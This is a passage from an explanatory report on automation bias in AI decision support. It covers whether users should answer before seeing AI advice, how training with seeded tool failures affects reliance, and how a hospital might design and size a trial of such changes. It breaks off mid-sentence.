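They also cite a more favourable result from an experiment by Green and Chen, in which people estimated how likely defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who gave an estimate before and after seeing the algorithm's figure were more accurate than those who saw the figure first or not at all.

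### Reading the evidence before a summary

Part of the benefit may come from seeing the evidence before the advice, even if the user records nothing. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people evaluate four Amazon products. Everyone read a product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four of the reviews, or the four reviews followed by the summary. The researchers had edited each summary to be clearly positive or clearly negative.

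Participants rated the product after every stage, so all of them had recorded an opinion before they saw the summary. The summary moved attitudes towards its side by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, but by only about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

Since both groups had already recorded an opinion, the difference must come from having read the reviews. An unaided answer based on a quick glance at a case may therefore give little protection. Delaying the answer buttons until the user has opened the main evidence would be better than asking for an answer as soon as the case loads.

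The smaller shift was not necessarily an improvement, because a summary should add little for someone who has just read the reviews, and an opinion about a dog leash can't be checked against a right answer. Wang and colleagues also found that people underestimated the summaries' influence. Participants ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases, but it changed their opinions more than the reviews did in about 28%.

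### When the tool sees the user's answer

If a tool is usually right, delaying its advice prevents fewer errors and puts more of its benefit at risk. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 70 US clinicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. It analysed each case, compared its analysis with the clinician's and commented on the differences. Of the clinicians, 43 gave their own answer before seeing the AI's analysis and could use conventional resources, such as medical databases and web searches. The other 27 saw the AI's analysis first. Graders who did not know the source of each answer scored the reasoning, the diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

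| Way of working | Average score | Gain over conventional resources (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% | – |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | not reported |

The scores for conventional resources come from the clinicians' first answers, before they consulted the AI. No separate group answered a second time without AI, so part of the 6.8-point gain may be due to having another chance to answer.

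The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the clinician-first group (interval −1.7 to 7.6), so the trial did not establish which order is better overall. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). That was one of several secondary comparisons, and Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory. They planted no errors in the advice, so the trial provides little evidence about how well clinicians resist wrong advice. Even so, when clinicians consulted the AI after answering, their scores for diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases, though they rose in 52.

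The clinicians who answered first also received less independent advice. They pasted their answers into the tool along with the case. The tool was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of 29 cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it had not seen a clinician's answers, the figure was 3%. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

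If the AI sees a clinician's wrong diagnosis before it generates its advice, it may repeat that diagnosis, and the clinician may take the repetition as confirmation. The software can prevent this by generating the advice from the case alone, storing it, and showing it after the clinician has answered. A separate step can then compare the two. Because the trial did not keep the advice separate from the clinician's answer, it cannot show how well answering first works when the advice is independent.

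### Advice on request or only after a disagreement

A tool can show advice only when the user asks for it or has given a different answer, instead of delaying it in every case. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested these designs in three experiments. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, as a border officer does with a passport. The AI was right for 92.5% of the pairs.

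In one experiment, 80 people either saw the AI's verdict from the start or had to press a key to reveal it. When they had to press a key, they did so in 27% of cases. They followed the verdict more often in those cases than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked for it when they were unsure. When they did not ask, they avoided the AI's errors but also missed its correct verdicts. Overall accuracy was about the same in both designs.

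In another, 77 people always saw the verdict, and a number showing how similar the two faces were was either always visible or available on request. When it was available on request, people asked for it in 13% of cases and followed the verdict less often in those cases. They seem to have asked for it when they already doubted the verdict, and seeing it did not remove the doubt. Again, overall accuracy did not improve.

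The remaining experiment, with 86 people, was closest to the unaided-first procedure. Each person judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with the verdict visible from the start and 40 by answering first and seeing the verdict only if it disagreed. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of errors per 1,000 pairs:

| Errors per 1,000 pairs | Verdict from the start | Verdict only after a disagreement |
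|---|---|---|
| AI right, final answer wrong | 56 | 40 |
| AI wrong, final answer wrong | 21 | 28 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

The difference in the totals was not statistically significant, but the differences in the two kinds of error were, and they went in opposite directions. People who answered first made better use of the AI's correct verdicts but ended up with its wrong answer more often.

This is the opposite of Kokje and colleagues' general conclusion that delayed advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Their conclusion rests partly on how often people followed the verdict when it appeared. In the answer-first design, the verdict appeared only to people who had just reached the opposite answer, so they followed it less often than people who saw it for every pair. The apparent under-reliance disappears once we also count the pairs on which people already agreed with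 the AI.

In 19 of the 28 errors in the right-hand column where the AI was wrong, the person's first answer matched the AI's wrong verdict, so no advice appeared. Showing the verdict would have confirmed the mistake. No rule for timing the advice can catch these shared errors, but sending a second person a random sample of cases where the first person and the AI agreed can catch some of them and show how common they are.

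### Do people cling to their first answers?

The main objection to answering first is that people defend what they have written, even against good advice. Three studies of advice between people give this objection some support (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012). Participants used other people's opinions to estimate the calories in foods. Those who could not form their own estimate beforehand were more accurate than those who could, because people with their own estimates stuck too closely to them. But a clinician cannot simply suspend judgement, since human review is meant to use evidence that the tool may have missed or misread.

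In the face-matching experiment, people kept a wrong first answer 41% of the time when the AI was right, and kept a right first answer 84% of the time when the AI was wrong. Relative AI reliance was therefore 0.59 and relative self-reliance was 0.84. These sum to 1.43, well above the 1 that random switching would produce, so people were not just sticking to their first answers regardless of whether the AI was right.

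Some resistance was also sensible. The AI was right on 92.5% of all pairs but on only about 64% of those where it disagreed with the person, because its correct answers usually matched the person's first answer and its mistakes usually did not. A user who relies on the overall accuracy figure would therefore trust the tool too much when it disagrees with them. It might help to tell users how often the tool has been right when it disagreed with people like them, although none of these experiments tried this.

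The harm from answering first depends on how people respond when they see the advice immediately. In this experiment, people who answered first kept a wrong answer 41% of the time, but those who saw the advice immediately rejected right verdicts even more often. The veterinary radiologists showed the opposite pattern, agreeing less with right advice after answering first. In the court experiments, people gave up their first answers too easily, as did many analysts in the Anthropic trial who had already taken a side. The risk of keeping a wrong first answer is real, but its size varies too much to assume that it will or won't outweigh the benefit.

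How the software handles disagreement may matter as much as the first answer. Liu and Wu randomly assigned their physicians to four versions of the procedure, with 24 in each. Final accuracy was 59% in the control group. It was 72% in the version that displayed a message about responsibility when the physician and ChatGPT disagreed. It was 50% in the version that said the physician and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. Physicians revised their diagnoses more often in both of these versions than in the control group. A message that the physician bore full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy (60%).

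All four groups answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment does not show whether answering first is better than seeing the advice first. It suggests that a prompt can help people decide which answers to change, but the groups were small, and the effect may fade as physicians get used to the prompt.

### What would count as a real gain

Asking for an unaided answer first helps if final answers contain fewer errors than those of an advice-first group on the same cases, with the more serious kind of error weighted more heavily. Less agreement with the tool is not enough to show a gain, and neither is more switching, since the two versions of Liu and Wu's procedure that increased switching had opposite effects on accuracy. The later section on testing a change explains how to calculate the break-even point.

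The comparison must use final answers and include the cases where user and tool agreed from the start. If one kind of error rises while the other falls, the tester should also compare the groups' sensitivity (d').

By this standard, Green and Chen found a gain, as did Rader and colleagues in the studies of human advice described earlier. But forcing people to think first left overall accuracy unchanged in the meal experiment, and the differences in total errors in the face-matching and clinician trials were too small to distinguish from chance. These results do not rule out a benefit where missing the tool's errors is especially harmful, because overall accuracy counts every mistake equally.

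The benefit also has to justify the time. The veterinary radiologists were no slower when they answered first, but the clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues took about 92 seconds longer per case when they followed the procedure. At 20 cases a day, that adds about half an hour. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using such steps only when they are most likely to improve the decision, for example when the AI's output is uncertain.

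Before choosing those cases, a designer should find out how often users working alone are right on cases the tool is known to get wrong. In the meal experiment, people without AI picked the right ingredient in 49% of the questions that the AI got wrong, so there were many right answers to protect. If that figure were only 5%, asking for an answer first could protect very few, and the time would be better spent sending doubtful cases to someone with more expertise.

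## The order of practice in training

Asking for an unaided answer takes time in every case. A training course takes time only once, so it would be a cheaper remedy if its effects lasted. Planning the order of practice involves three separate choices. For example, a hospital that trains radiologists to use a tumour-detection tool can:

- have trainees read scans alone before they meet the tool, or start them with the tool
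- begin the aided scans with a run of right verdicts, or include a wrong one early
- let trainees experience the tool's failures, or only tell them that failures happen

Most of the evidence comes from simulations that lasted a few hours at most. It suggests that wrong advice makes people more careful if they find out it was wrong. If they don't, they may learn to repeat the error.

### Unaided practice before aided practice

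Practising alone gave no visible protection in the most direct test of the first choice. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. A fictitious AI labelled each image positive or negative. Its labels were right except on images with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always labelled wrongly.

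In their third experiment, 197 people classified 40 images with the AI and 40 without it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to start with or without the AI. The table shows how often people misclassified the images that the AI always got wrong.

| Group | First 40 images | Last 40 images |
|---|---|---|
| Started with the AI | 37% (with the AI) | 33% (alone) |
| Started alone | 7% (alone) | 37% (with the AI) |

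People who started alone made few errors until they were given the AI, and then made as many as the other group had made with it. With about 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that comparison runs from roughly 11 points fewer errors to 11 points more, so a modest benefit is still possible.

Participants also had little to learn from the unaided images, since everyone had already passed a short practice test and the 7% error rate shows that they could do the task. The experiment therefore shows that competence does not stop people from deferring to the tool, but not whether months of unaided practice would help a trainee who cannot yet read a scan. That trainee has a simpler reason to practise without the tool, because someone who cannot read scans cannot recognise when the tool is wrong.

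Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to stop people from following it either, since 81% of participants said they had noticed some. Individual error rates varied almost as much as they could have, given the average, so many people must have followed the AI on nearly all of the misleading images and many others on almost none. A course may therefore do more good by identifying trainees who follow the AI even when it is wrong than by giving everyone the same extra practice.

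### Errors that remain after the tool is gone

More surprisingly, people who had started with the AI still made its characteristic mistake on 33% of the relevant images after they stopped using it, compared with 7% for people who had never used it (top row of the table). They also tended to apply the AI's error to five new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. They classified an average of 3.7 of these in the direction of the error, compared with 2.7 for the other group.

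An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 199 people, found a smaller effect. Those who had used the AI misclassified 18% of the relevant images afterwards, compared with 5% for those who had always worked alone. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* also reports that people who repeatedly use biased AI systems become more biased themselves, across several kinds of task.

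Vicente and Matute suggest that people may need time to start paying full attention again once the help stops, or that they may have learned a new rule from the AI's labels. Learning a new rule would better explain why they extended the error to images they had not seen before. But the unaided test came straight after the aided images, so it does not show whether such errors last for weeks.

An overall score can hide this problem. Based on the published error rates, people who had used the AI classified about 90% of the clear images correctly when they worked alone, compared with 97% for people who had not used it yet. On the images the AI always got wrong, the figures were 67% and 93%. A hospital that gave trainees an ordinary mixed test might be satisfied with 90% and miss the learned error.

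No group in these experiments worked alone, then with the AI and then alone again, so we cannot tell whether early unaided practice would prevent the carry-over. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used that order in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, though their aid made only one error. They trained 56 engineering students for a day to find faults in a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. On the second day, students in the aided groups worked alone for 40 minutes, then with one of three aids for two hours, and then alone again. A comparison group worked without an aid throughout.

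The students who had used an aid diagnosed faults as accurately at the end as at the start, and faster. Students whose aid only gave a diagnosis, or also listed the steps to take, got better at controlling the oxygen supply by hand, while those whose aid also carried out the steps got slightly worse. One explanation is that all the students kept practising diagnosis by checking the aid's answers, but the last group had no reason to practise manual control. If so, a course should give unaided practice in whatever the tool will do without the user's involvement.

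### Experiencing failures or only hearing about them

The same research group in Berlin had already used the spacecraft simulation to test training that includes failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) ran an experiment with 24 people, some of whom experienced rare failures of the aid during training. Those people later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly before accepting them, though not perfectly.

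That experiment provides much weaker evidence on commission errors. According to Manzey and colleagues, five participants (21%) followed a wrong diagnosis. If the groups were equal in size, even a four-to-one split could easily be chance. The experiment supports failure training as a way to increase checking, but it was too small to show whether the training also reduced commission errors.

People also learn to distrust only the part of the tool they have seen fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) told all participants that the aid could fail and warned them to check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults in training, and an experimenter gave feedback after each part. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and gave one wrong diagnosis.

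| Error in the test | Only told about failures | Also experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The training greatly reduced omission errors at the first missed alarm but did not reduce commission errors. Bahner and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the reverse. People who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm. A hospital's training should therefore include both kinds of failure, a tumour that the tool misses and a healthy scan that it flags.

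The middle row of the table shows that, after overlooking one fault, the group that had only heard about failures did almost as well as the trained group. This suggests that such training is useful because it lets people learn from experience before the test begins. In a clinic, someone without the training could first learn this lesson by missing a patient's tumour. The experiment had only 23 usable participants, so the percentages are rough.

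#### What a warning can do

Telling people about failures takes less work than staging them, and the wording may matter. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, gave 175 students the tissue task and varied what they were told about the AI. All the students classified images with the AI and then alone. The table shows their error rates on the images the AI always got wrong.

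| What students read beforehand | With the AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |

The first two messages give the same information, but the one about errors appears to have worked better, though the difference between those two groups could be due to chance. In direct comparisons between groups, the only significant difference was between the first and last rows, in the second half of the aided images. The differences in the unaided phase were not significant, so this experiment alone does not show that a warning stops people from learning the AI's error.

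Two further experiments in the paper tested a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased. The warning reduced carry-over, but people who were warned and used the AI still made more errors than people who had worked without it.

Knowing the AI's error rate does not seem to keep people from following its mistakes. The students who had read nothing about its accuracy estimated the error rate best, at 22% when it was actually 17%, yet they followed the wrong labels most often. A warning may work by reminding people to look at the image, but reminders have had mixed results elsewhere. AI training also did not stop the physicians in Pakistan from deferring to planted errors.

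### How failures and good experience change behaviour over time

Training is worthwhile only if people stay careful after a long run of correct advice. Manzey and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, with 88 engineering students and the life-support simulation. For half the students, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

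| Earlier experience | After 5 right diagnoses | After 20 right diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One wrong diagnosis at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, an early failure reduced commission errors from 20% to 5%. This is a large effect for a single failure, but it is based on 11 errors, and one more in the second row would have made the difference statistically non-significant.

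The early failure also made students check more thoroughly. In the longer sessions, those who had experienced it looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, without taking significantly longer. Their trust in the aid fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking nearly everything afterwards, which is close to what a trainer would want.

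A long run of correct diagnoses did not produce more commission errors, contrary to what the researchers expected. The numbers are too small to rule out such an effect, and the longest session lasted about two hours, whereas a radiologist may use a tool for years.

Every student had first learned to find faults without help. In *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey add that only students who passed a test of this skill could continue. Nine of the 44 students who had not experienced an automation failure still followed the wrong diagnosis, which is further evidence that being able to find faults unaided is not enough.

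#### Looking without taking in the evidence

More checking does not prevent every error. Of the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened them all, but when the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the readings had shown, four could not answer correctly. Three of them reported a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow had been much too low.

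In the first experiment too, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every necessary reading, but they had spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error. A course that only teaches trainees to open the evidence may therefore train them to click through it without reading it. Asking them what they found would show whether they had read it.

Two of the 44 students with failure experience still made the error, so training may reduce automation bias without preventing it. These results therefore conflict less than they seem to with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review Manzey co-wrote, which states that training cannot prevent automation bias.

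### Right or wrong advice first

An early failure could also put people off a good tool. Nourani and colleagues report in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) that, in their earlier work, both good and bad first impressions affected how much people relied on a system and how they thought it worked. Vicente and Matute cite research by Nourani's group and others in which people who saw an AI fail from the beginning became less optimistic about its reliability and followed its advice less. They warn that early failures can also make people too reluctant to use AI.

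First impressions don't always matter. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, starting with three right or three wrong suggestions made no clear difference. The order of right and wrong suggestions also had no effect on the physicians in the neuroimaging experiment mentioned earlier. Differences between Beck's design and the ones in this section may explain why Beck's experiment found no clear effect.

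| Task | Wrong advice that people met | How they could discover it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in a life-support system (Manzey and colleagues) | One diagnosis, before 5 or 20 right ones | A wrong repair left the alarm on | Fewer people followed a later wrong diagnosis |
| Emissions figures (Beck and colleagues) | Three suggestions in a row, before four more wrong ones and three right ones | Comparing the figure with a table and the rules | No clear effect |
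| Tissue images (Vicente and Matute) | Ten labels, after at least five right ones | Comparing the colours | Errors increased while the AI was present |

Feedback may be the most important difference. A student who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the life-support system soon saw that the repair had failed. Participants in the emissions experiment missed many wrong suggestions, so some who began with three wrong ones may never have realised it. In the tissue task, people had repeated chances to see that the AI was wrong, but nothing happened when they accepted its labels. They followed more of the wrong labels as the session went on.

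The cases after the opening ones could matter too. People who began the emissions task with three correct suggestions soon had the chance to find errors as well. In the life-support system, the aid worked perfectly between the early failure and the last fault, which made the early failure stand out. The life-support students had also spent hours learning the task, while the people checking emissions figures saw only ten tables. No experiment varied these features one at a time, so we cannot say which explains the difference.

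#### What an early failure might cost

None of the failure-training results above shows how often people went on to reject right advice. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose a tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and training with failures changes users' behaviour as follows:

| Error | Without failure training | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 20% of 50 = 10 | 5% of 50 = 2.5 |
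| Right advice rejected | 2% of 950 = 19 | 4% of 950 = 38 |
| Total errors | 29 | 40.5 |

The training prevents three-quarters of the errors users make by accepting wrong advice, but they make more errors overall because they also reject more right advice, which is much more common. The training would be worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice were more than about 2.5 times as serious as rejecting right advice. A course should therefore also include scans that trainees often misread alone but the tool reads correctly, so that they learn when to follow it.

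### A trial of earlier helpful advice

A tool's successes may make people less careful. *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026), a registered trial at the University of Stavanger in Norway, tests whether people who have received helpful advice move further towards misleading advice later. The participants had at least a year of formal responsibility for leading other people's work, and they made three business decisions:

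1. Estimate the value of a warehouse. The seller hints at $5.2 million, but comparable sales suggest $4.44 million.
2. Estimate the chance that a job candidate who passed a test belongs to the best 1%. The right answer is about 16%, because most people who pass the test are false positives.
3. Decide whether to spend another $10 million launching a product that has already cost $90 million. Forecasts expect the launch to lose money.

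One group answered the first two questions, saw good AI advice and could then revise. The other group answered them without AI advice. On the third question, both groups answered and then saw the same misleading advice, which recommended the launch to protect the money already spent. The main measure is how far people moved towards or away from that recommendation.

Data collection ended on 1 September 2026 with 102 eligible participants, about half the target of 200. The registry entry, last updated on 6 November 2026, lists no results, paper or public data.

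A null result from this trial would not be very informative. If about half the people in one group recommend the launch, the share in the other group would have to differ by roughly 28 percentage points for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A positive result could have causes other than trust. The group with earlier advice had also practised revising its answers, and the good advice had warned about specific biases, which might help people recognise a bad argument in the third case. Rønning therefore describes the trial as a test of exposure to the whole procedure, not of trust alone.

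### A sample course

The course below is for radiologists learning to use a tumour-detection tool. "Tested" means an experiment compared people with and without that part of the course, though none of the experiments involved radiologists in training. "Inferred" means related results support the part, but no experiment tested it directly. "Untested" means the part rests on reasoning alone.

| Part | What trainees do | Status | Basis |
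|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unaided scans | Read scans alone, with feedback, until they pass a test | Inferred | People need the skill to recognise an error, but in the tissue experiment unaided practice gave no protection by itself |
| 2. Warning | Read what share of the tool's verdicts are wrong | Tested | A message about errors reduced deference in the tissue task, though modestly |
| 3. Early failures | Meet one missed tumour and one false flag among the first ten aided scans, with feedback after each scan | Tested in part | Each kind of failure improved checking of the same function in the life-support simulation, but no experiment combined them |
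| 4. Evidence question | Say what the scan shows before seeing whether their answer was right | Untested | Some students opened the right readings but could not report what they showed |
| 5. Mixed practice | Read 100 more aided scans, including six seeded errors at unpredictable points, with feedback after each scan | Inferred | One early failure had lasting effects within a session, but nobody compared different schedules of repeated failures |
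| 6. Hard scans with right advice | Read scans that people often get wrong alone and the tool gets right | Untested | This may prevent failure training from making users reject good advice |
| 7. Delayed unaided test | Read new scans alone three months later | Untested at this delay | Tool errors carried over to unaided work in the same session |

In parts 3 and 5, trainees have to get feedback after each scan, not at the end of the session as in a test of automation bias. Training is meant to change behaviour, and trainees who never discover that they missed a seeded error could get into the habit of missing such errors.

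Trainees should also know that the tool may be wrong more often in the practice scans than in the clinic. Otherwise they may leave the course believing the tool is less accurate than it is. The feedback should explain which features of the scan contradicted the verdict, because a trainee who learns only that the tool was wrong won't know what to look for in the next scan.

#### Reading the delayed test

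Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a simple measure of how unaided skill changes:

rate of change = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) ÷ time between them

They have tried the measure only in a computer simulation, but a hospital could use it with real scores. It should calculate the rate separately for the kinds of scan that the tool tends to misread. Suppose the trainees get these results:

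| Scans | End of course | Three months later | Change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scans | 84% | 81% | −1 point |
| Kinds that the tool tends to misread | 78% | 60% | −6 points |

The first row might reflect ordinary forgetting. The second suggests that trainees have picked up the tool's errors, particularly if their new mistakes match its usual outputs. To find out whether the tool is responsible, the hospital needs a comparison group that takes the same course and then reads scans without the tool for the same three months. If that group's score on the second kind of scan drops by only two points a month, the tool probably accounts for the other four points.

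The test should use new scans, since trainees may remember the old ones, and the two sets must be equally difficult. It also needs enough scans of the second kind. With 20 of them per trainee, one answer changes an individual's score by five points. The hospital should therefore judge the course by the group's average, and retest any trainee with a low score before drawing conclusions about that person.

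A hospital with little time could start with parts 2 and 3, which have the most direct evidence and would add only a written warning and ten scans to an existing course. The delayed test would come next, because without it nobody would know whether trainees had started to repeat the tool's mistakes.

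## Testing a change and checking it in daily use

The published experiments involved other tools and other people, so an organisation that plans to change its answer form or the order of answering should test the change on its own staff. It should also keep checking afterwards, because people may behave differently once the trial ends and the tool becomes routine.

### A trial of two changes at once

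Suppose a hospital's radiologists see the tool's advice as soon as a scan opens, and answer on a form that makes agreeing quicker than disagreeing. The hospital is considering the equal-effort form described earlier and the unaided-first order. In a two-by-two trial, it randomly assigns each radiologist to one of the four combinations of form and order. These invented figures are the share of wrong advice that each group followed.

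| | Advice-first | Unaided-first | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current form | 65% | 45% | −20 points |
| Equal-effort form | 55% | 45% | −10 points |
| Average | 60% | 45% | −15 points |

The hospital compares the two columns to measure the effect of order, and the two rows to measure the effect of the form (an average of 55% against 50%). Every radiologist contributes to both comparisons, so two separate trials would need twice as many people for the same precision.

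The trial can also show an interaction, where the effect of one change depends on the other. Here the new form helps radiologists who see the advice first but makes no difference to those who have already answered alone. If that pattern were real, a hospital that adopted the unaided-first order would not need the new form to reduce over-reliance.

The groups should differ only in form and order, so they need the same scans, advice layout and instructions. The two groups that start unaided should record their first answers in the same way, and the form under test should appear with the advice. Each radiologist should stay in one group throughout the trial.

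The results should not depend on a few unusual errors. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues cite research on performance tests in which a person's score depended heavily on which tasks they happened to get (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026). The hospital could collect 40 of the tool's real errors and give each radiologist a random ten of them, mixed with 90 scans the tool got right.

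### Outcomes to set in advance

The hospital should write down its outcomes before the trial starts, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards.

| Outcome | What to record |
|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | Share of wrong verdicts that match the final answer |
| Rejecting right advice | Share of right verdicts that the final answer contradicts |
| Final accuracy | Share of right final answers, recalculated for the tool's usual error rate |
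| Time | Minutes from opening the scan to the final answer, including any second opinion |
| Later unaided performance | Accuracy on new scans without the tool, three months later |

All five use answers that every group gives. The switching rates described earlier need a first answer, which the advice-first groups never record.

A test should have one main outcome, because testing several raises the risk of a false positive. With five independent outcomes and no real effects, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level is about 23%. The sample-size calculation below uses following wrong advice as the main outcome, but the decision to adopt a change should also depend on how often people reject right advice.

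The hospital needs a separate rule for scoring "cannot tell" answers, since only the new form has that option. If it counts them as not following wrong advice, the new form could look safer just because radiologists refer every hard scan to a colleague. It would be fairer to report referrals separately and use the colleague's decision as the final answer.

Final accuracy is a poor measure of how well people check. If the tool is right on 90% of scans, someone who accepts every verdict scores 90%. Someone who catches 40% of its errors and never rejects right advice scores only 94%. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of simply copying the AI the "AI floor". For a single test question, their model is:

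chance of success = floor + (1 − floor) × chance of succeeding through skill

share of information left about the person = 1 − (floor ÷ chance of success)

If copying the advice gives the right answer to a question 90% of the time and this user answers it correctly 94% of the time, only about 4% of the information about the user's skill remains. The hospital can learn much more by separately reporting the cases where the advice was wrong.

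An average can also hide a dangerous mistake. Peh and colleagues mention a medical school where many candidates with high overall marks missed actions essential to patient safety. They recommend capping the score when there is a serious failure, so that good work elsewhere cannot make up for it. In the hospital's trial, this could mean counting missed aggressive tumours separately.

The three-month test needs more planning than the rest. It is useful only if the radiologists keep using their assigned version until then, since a single session is unlikely to change their unaided skill much. The delayed test in the sample course could also be used here.

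### How many people the trial needs

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a fall from 60% to 45% in following wrong advice. It chooses the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the fall is really that large. The standard formula is:

decisions per compared group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.45, each group needs about 170 decisions.

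That number assumes independent decisions, but ten decisions by one radiologist resemble each other. The within-person correlation expresses how much. It is 0 if one person's decisions are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if each person either follows every wrong verdict or rejects every one. The correction is called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (seeded errors per person − 1) × within-person correlation

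With ten seeded errors and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The hospital then needs 170 × 2.8 = 476 decisions, or 48 people, in each compared group. The two-by-two trial compares one half of its participants with the other, so it needs 96 people in total, or 24 for each combination.

More seeded errors per person save surprisingly few people, and a higher correlation adds many.

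| Seeded errors per person | People per compared group, correlation 0.2 | People per compared group, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 102 |
| 10 | 48 | 94 |
| 20 | 41 | 90 |
| 40 | 38 | 88 |

The correlation could well be above 0.2, since people in the tissue-image experiments by Vicente and Matute differed widely in how often they followed wrong labels. A small pilot would give a rough estimate of it before the hospital chooses a sample size.

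Few hospitals have 96 radiologists. A department with 24, 12 in each group, would have 80% power to detect a fall only if it was about 30 points or more. Several hospitals could run the trial together, or one hospital could treat its own result as a rough guide and rely more on checks after the change.

#### Rejections of right advice

A trial that is large enough for one kind of error may be too small for the other. Each radiologist sees 90 scans with right advice. With the same correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 18.8, so the 48 people in a compared group provide about as much information as 230 independent decisions. If the change raised rejections of right advice from 5% to 12%, the trial would have a 77% chance of detecting it. It could easily miss a rise from 5% to 8%, which might still do more harm than the change prevents, because right advice is much more common. The hospital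 should therefore publish the confidence interval for this outcome and not treat a non-significant rise as no rise.

#### Why the interaction needs more people

The main effect of training order is the difference between two groups of 48 people. The interaction is the difference between the order effects for the two forms, each estimated from two groups of 24. Halving the groups doubles the variance of each order effect, and subtracting one from the other doubles it again, so the interaction's variance is four times that of the main effect.

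Detecting an interaction of 15 points would take four times as many people, or 384 instead of 96. Interactions are usually smaller than main effects. In the invented results, the interaction is 10 points (the difference between 20 and 10), and detecting it would take about nine times as many people as the original 96, or 864.

A single hospital should therefore treat the interaction as a clue for later research. If it only wants to know whether to introduce both changes together, it can assign everyone to either the current version or the version with both changes. In the invented results, these two groups differ by 20 percentage points (65% and 45%), and detecting that difference takes only about 27 people per group. However, the hospital would not know which change had helped or whether one was unnecessary.

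### When fewer accepted errors are worth it

Suppose the trial finds that advice-first users follow 95% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, while unaided-first users follow 88% and 35%. Answering first has cut over-reliance by 25 points and raised under-reliance by 7. Whether it also raises accuracy depends on how often the tool is right. On a yes-or-no question, where rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer, the two effects balance when:

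7 × share of cases with right advice = 25 × share of cases with wrong advice

The unaided-first order gives higher accuracy only when the tool is right in fewer than 25 ÷ 32, or about 78%, of cases.

| Tool is right in | Errors per 1,000 cases, advice-first | Errors per 1,000 cases, unaided-first |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of cases | 215 | 189 |
| 78% of cases | 171 | 171 |
| 95% of cases | 78 | 132 |

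With a tool that is right 95% of the time, the unaided-first order prevents 12.5 acceptances of wrong advice per 1,000 cases but adds 66.5 rejections of right advice. It reduces total harm only if accepting wrong advice is more than 5.3 times (66.5 ÷ 12.5) as harmful as rejecting right advice. A hospital might well consider a missed tumour more than 5.3 times as serious as an unnecessary second scan. But rejecting right advice that a tumour is present also means a missed tumour, so the hospital would need a separate calculation for those cases.

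The same figures raise the question of whether the review is useful at all. Someone who accepted every verdict would make only 50 errors per 1,000 cases, fewer than either group. Compared with accepting everything, advice-first users catch 20 wrong verdicts and overturn 47.5 right ones. Their review is worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice costs more than about 2.4 times as much as rejecting right advice. The best policy for these users would therefore be:

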